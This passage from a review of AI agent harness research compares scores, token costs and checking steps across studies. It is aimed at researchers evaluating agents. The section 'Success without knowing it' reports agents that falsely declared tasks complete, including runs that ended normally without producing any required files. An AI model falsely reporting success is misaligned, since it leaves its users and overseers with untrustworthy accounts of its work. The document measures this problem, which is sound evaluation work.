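When the parts were added separately, tools for reading, writing and finding files raised the scores by 4.6 points with Qwen and 3.5 with DeepSeek. Condensing the history cut the number of input tokens by more than half but lowered the scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because the agents lost requirements they needed later. General-purpose helper agents, such as one for design and one for repairs, also lowered the scores.

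The largest gains, 5.9 and 4.5 points, came from adding three specialised helper agents. One studied the original program's behaviour, one ran the original and new programs and compared the results, and one reviewed the final submission. The comparison was a real check because the original program determined the right answer and the agent could not change it. The experiment added all three helpers at once, so it does not show how much of the gain came from checking.

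Records of the runs suggest that part of it did. Without the additions, agents often tried the original program only a few times, assumed they understood it and tested their own version lightly. On one task, an agent tried the original 3 times in mini-SWE-agent and passed 62% of the hidden tests, compared with 45 times and 75% in NanoHarness. Other agents wasted time on small details. On another task, the number of trials fell from 133 to 43 with NanoHarness, and the share of tests passed rose from 25% to 68%. Hu and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations.

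The models ran with their reasoning mode turned off, which may have made the elaborate harnesses look more useful. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, turning off reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but slightly raised it in the other two harnesses. The comparison used 45 tasks, so that difference may not be reliable.

The largest gains come from harnesses that stronger models write for weaker ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the weaker model answered questions about what characters in a story believe or want, such as where someone will look for an object that another person has moved. The researchers gave the stronger model 5% of the questions with their answers, and it wrote a harness and improved it over several rounds. They then tested the harness on all 3,900 questions.

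GPT-5.4-mini answered 48.8% of the questions correctly without a harness, an average of 76.3% with one, and 91.2% with the best one. The larger GPT-5.4 answered 61.9% correctly without a harness. So on these questions, a good harness improved accuracy more than switching to the larger model did.

Harnesses from the same five builders raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 26 points and that of Gemini-3.5-flash, a stronger model, by 11. Nearly all of Gemini's gain came from BigToM, one of the four question sets, where the questions were regular enough for ordinary code to work out many of the answers. On the other three sets, Gemini gained about 1 point on average, compared with about 23 for GPT-5.4-mini, and it scored slightly lower with a harness on two of them.

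These harnesses did little checking. Of the 57 built for GPT-5.4-mini, 31 contained code that solved some of the questions directly, and only 7 had a step that verified an answer. The questions also didn't require a long sequence of actions. The study shows that a harness can do a weak model's work for it, which is different from catching the model's errors.

Other evidence suggests that harnesses have large effects. *How good is your harness?* uses a statistical method to separate the contributions of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It finds that choosing the best harness improves performance about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses suit some models better than others. But picking the best ones after seeing the scores favours lucky runs.

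*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) cites an experiment with five models in which the most capable one gained the most from the harness on the harder questions, contrary to the experimenter's prediction that better models would depend on it less. The paper also cites a comparison of six harnesses in which a single model's success rate varied by up to 44 points. Stronger models therefore do not always make the harness less important. They seem to reduce its importance most on short, familiar repairs, where the model already knows the procedure.

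### One service built forty times

A small experiment from October 2026 shows that the same harness can be worth its cost with one model but not with another. In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026), Naresh Jain had agents build a web service for finding products. The service had to validate requests, call a separate ordering service and validate its replies. After a successful search for available products, it had to publish only the first product to Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs.

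Every agent received the same detailed description of the service. Half also worked in a harness with formal specifications, examples and tests that they could run as they worked. When an agent finished, a separate program ran 178 acceptance tests that the agent had never seen. A run counted as a success only if the service started and passed every test. Each of two models made ten attempts with the harness and ten without it.

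GPT-6 Sol, the stronger model, succeeded in all ten runs with or without the harness. Without the harness, a run took about 7 minutes and cost $0.41 on average. With it, a run took about 20 minutes, used 10.5 times as many tokens and cost $2.68. Jain had expected the harness to save tokens by preventing wasted work.

GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, succeeded in 3 of 10 runs without the harness and in all 10 with it. A difference this large would be very unlikely if the harness had no effect. With the harness, Luna cost $0.27 per run, a third less than Sol without it. For this task, adding tests to the cheaper model was therefore better value than using the stronger model alone.

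The result for Sol shows little about whether strong models need outside checks in general. Sol made no errors that the acceptance tests could catch, so no harness could have raised its score. The same comparison would be much more informative on a service that Sol gets right only a third of the time. The perfect scores also leave some doubt, since an agent with a true success rate of 70% would occasionally succeed ten times in a row.

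It is also unclear whether checking caused Luna's improvement. The harness supplied specifications and examples as well as tests, so Luna may have made fewer errors in the first place. A third group of agents with the specifications but no way to run the tests could have separated the two effects.

Luna's owner could instead have run it repeatedly without the harness. At 3 successes in 10, it would take an average of 3.3 attempts to get a working service, so this would be cheaper than the harness if each attempt cost less than about 8 cents. But the owner would still need an outside check, such as the 178 acceptance tests, to tell which attempt had worked.

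### What a harness costs

Harnesses often affect the cost of a task more than the chance of success. The table shows the cost of the more expensive option divided by the cost of the cheaper one.

| Comparison | Ratio of costs | Success, expensive option first |
|---|---|---|
| Naresh Jain: GPT-6 Sol with and without a harness | 6.6 | 10 of 10 against 10 of 10 |
| *What Does a Harness Buy?*: GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code and OpenCode | 3.2–4.0 | 41 of 90 against 36 of 90 |
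| Arjmandi: Claude Opus 4.8 in the neutral harness and Anthropic's, per solved task | 1.3–1.6 | 50.0% against 48.8% |
| Arjmandi: GPT-5.5 in the neutral harness and OpenAI's, per solved task | 1.2 | 54.4% against 55.6% |

An agent's token use depends on how much text the harness sends with each request, how much of the history it keeps, and how many steps the model takes. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Claude Code sent about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every request, while mini-SWE-agent sent about 800. But mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code. The paper also cites a study in which token use nearly doubled over 35 successive releases of one harness, without a significant gain in score.

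A simple harness can be expensive too. With GLM 5.2, a run in Malena, the single-session harness, cost $12.12 in model fees, about six times as much as a run in one of the more elaborate harnesses. Malena sent its whole growing conversation again at every step, while the other harness regularly started new conversations. Brilliantov and colleagues point out that the hardware for a 24-hour run cost $24 to $85, more than the model fees in either harness.

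Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for a given model differed by at most 8 points across harnesses, but the OpenCode harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Part of that gap may well come from what Goose leaves out of its count. The paper's figures imply that Goose used only about 550 to 750 tokens per step, while OpenCode used more than 25,000 with the same model. An agent normally sends its instructions and history again at every step, which should take far more tokens than Goose reported. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the harnesses report token use differently but consider the ratio sound.

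Arjmandi made and corrected an error of this kind. Some harnesses include reused text in their count of input tokens, and others list it separately. The first version of the study counted reused text twice for the neutral harness, so 1,000 input tokens could appear as 1,950. The corrected ratio for Opus is still uncertain because 58 runs have no record of token use. Depending on how the unrecorded use was split between the two harnesses, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3.

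### Success without knowing it

Almost all of these studies measure success with hidden tests that run after the agent has stopped. The results show how often the agent succeeded, but not whether it could tell if its work was right.

Vats and Golev counted a false report of success only when an agent issued an explicit command to finish and then failed the task's tests. This happened in 14 of 100 runs with OpenHands-SDK and in none with Goose or OpenCode. The researchers put runs that stopped without the command in another category, which held 35 of Goose's 100 runs and 31 of OpenCode's. Some of those agents may have told the user that the work was complete, so the zeros do not show that either harness prevents false reports, although the researchers conclude that users can trust OpenCode when it reports success.

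Agents can also fail to recognise correct work. In Arjmandi's experiment, 81 runs with a final grade hit the 20-minute time limit, 80 of them under the neutral harness. In 22 of the 81, the agent had already produced a correct repair. With a reliable check, it could perhaps have stopped earlier in those runs, saving time and money without changing the score.

Brilliantov and colleagues measured how well agents choose among their own submissions. They compared the submission that scored best on the agent's own data to the one that scored best on the hidden test. When the harness started afresh for every attempt, the agent's choice ranked 6.8 percentile points below its best submission. In Malena's single session the gap was 1.9 points, perhaps because the model kept using the same scoring code, which made its scores easier to compare. Running three sessions in parallel raised the best submission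 by 2.5 points but the chosen one by only 1.3. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because the best submission on the hidden test may have come first partly by luck.

To isolate the effect of checking, an experiment has to turn the checks on and off while keeping the rest of the harness the same. Wang and Huang did this with Mingbird, a harness they built for small models that run on a home computer. Before it accepts a model's report that the work is finished, Mingbird runs six checks, such as whether the promised files exist and whether the agent has completed its plan. Wang and Huang compared Mingbird with four other harnesses on 18 tasks, using models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters.

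Some protection against false completion seemed necessary, because 127 of 357 runs across all five harnesses produced none of the required files, and 85 of those ended normally, as if the job were complete. Mingbird had the highest average score with every model. But turning off all six checks changed its score by at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none of the changes was statistically significant. With the smallest model, removing a different rule, which stopped the agent from repeating the same action, lowered the score by 0.41. Mingbird's advantage therefore came mostly from helping the model make progress.

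The test could have missed a moderate benefit, since 18 tasks can reveal only large differences. Most of the six checks also look for missing work rather than wrong answers. For a strong model, the closest comparison is Leni's breakdown of its spreadsheet agent, in which recalculating the workbook added 1.5 points and the rest of the harness added 9.5. In both cases, the whole harness helped a good deal and the check helped only a little. But both checks were weak, so the results are much less informative about a check as strict as Lean's.
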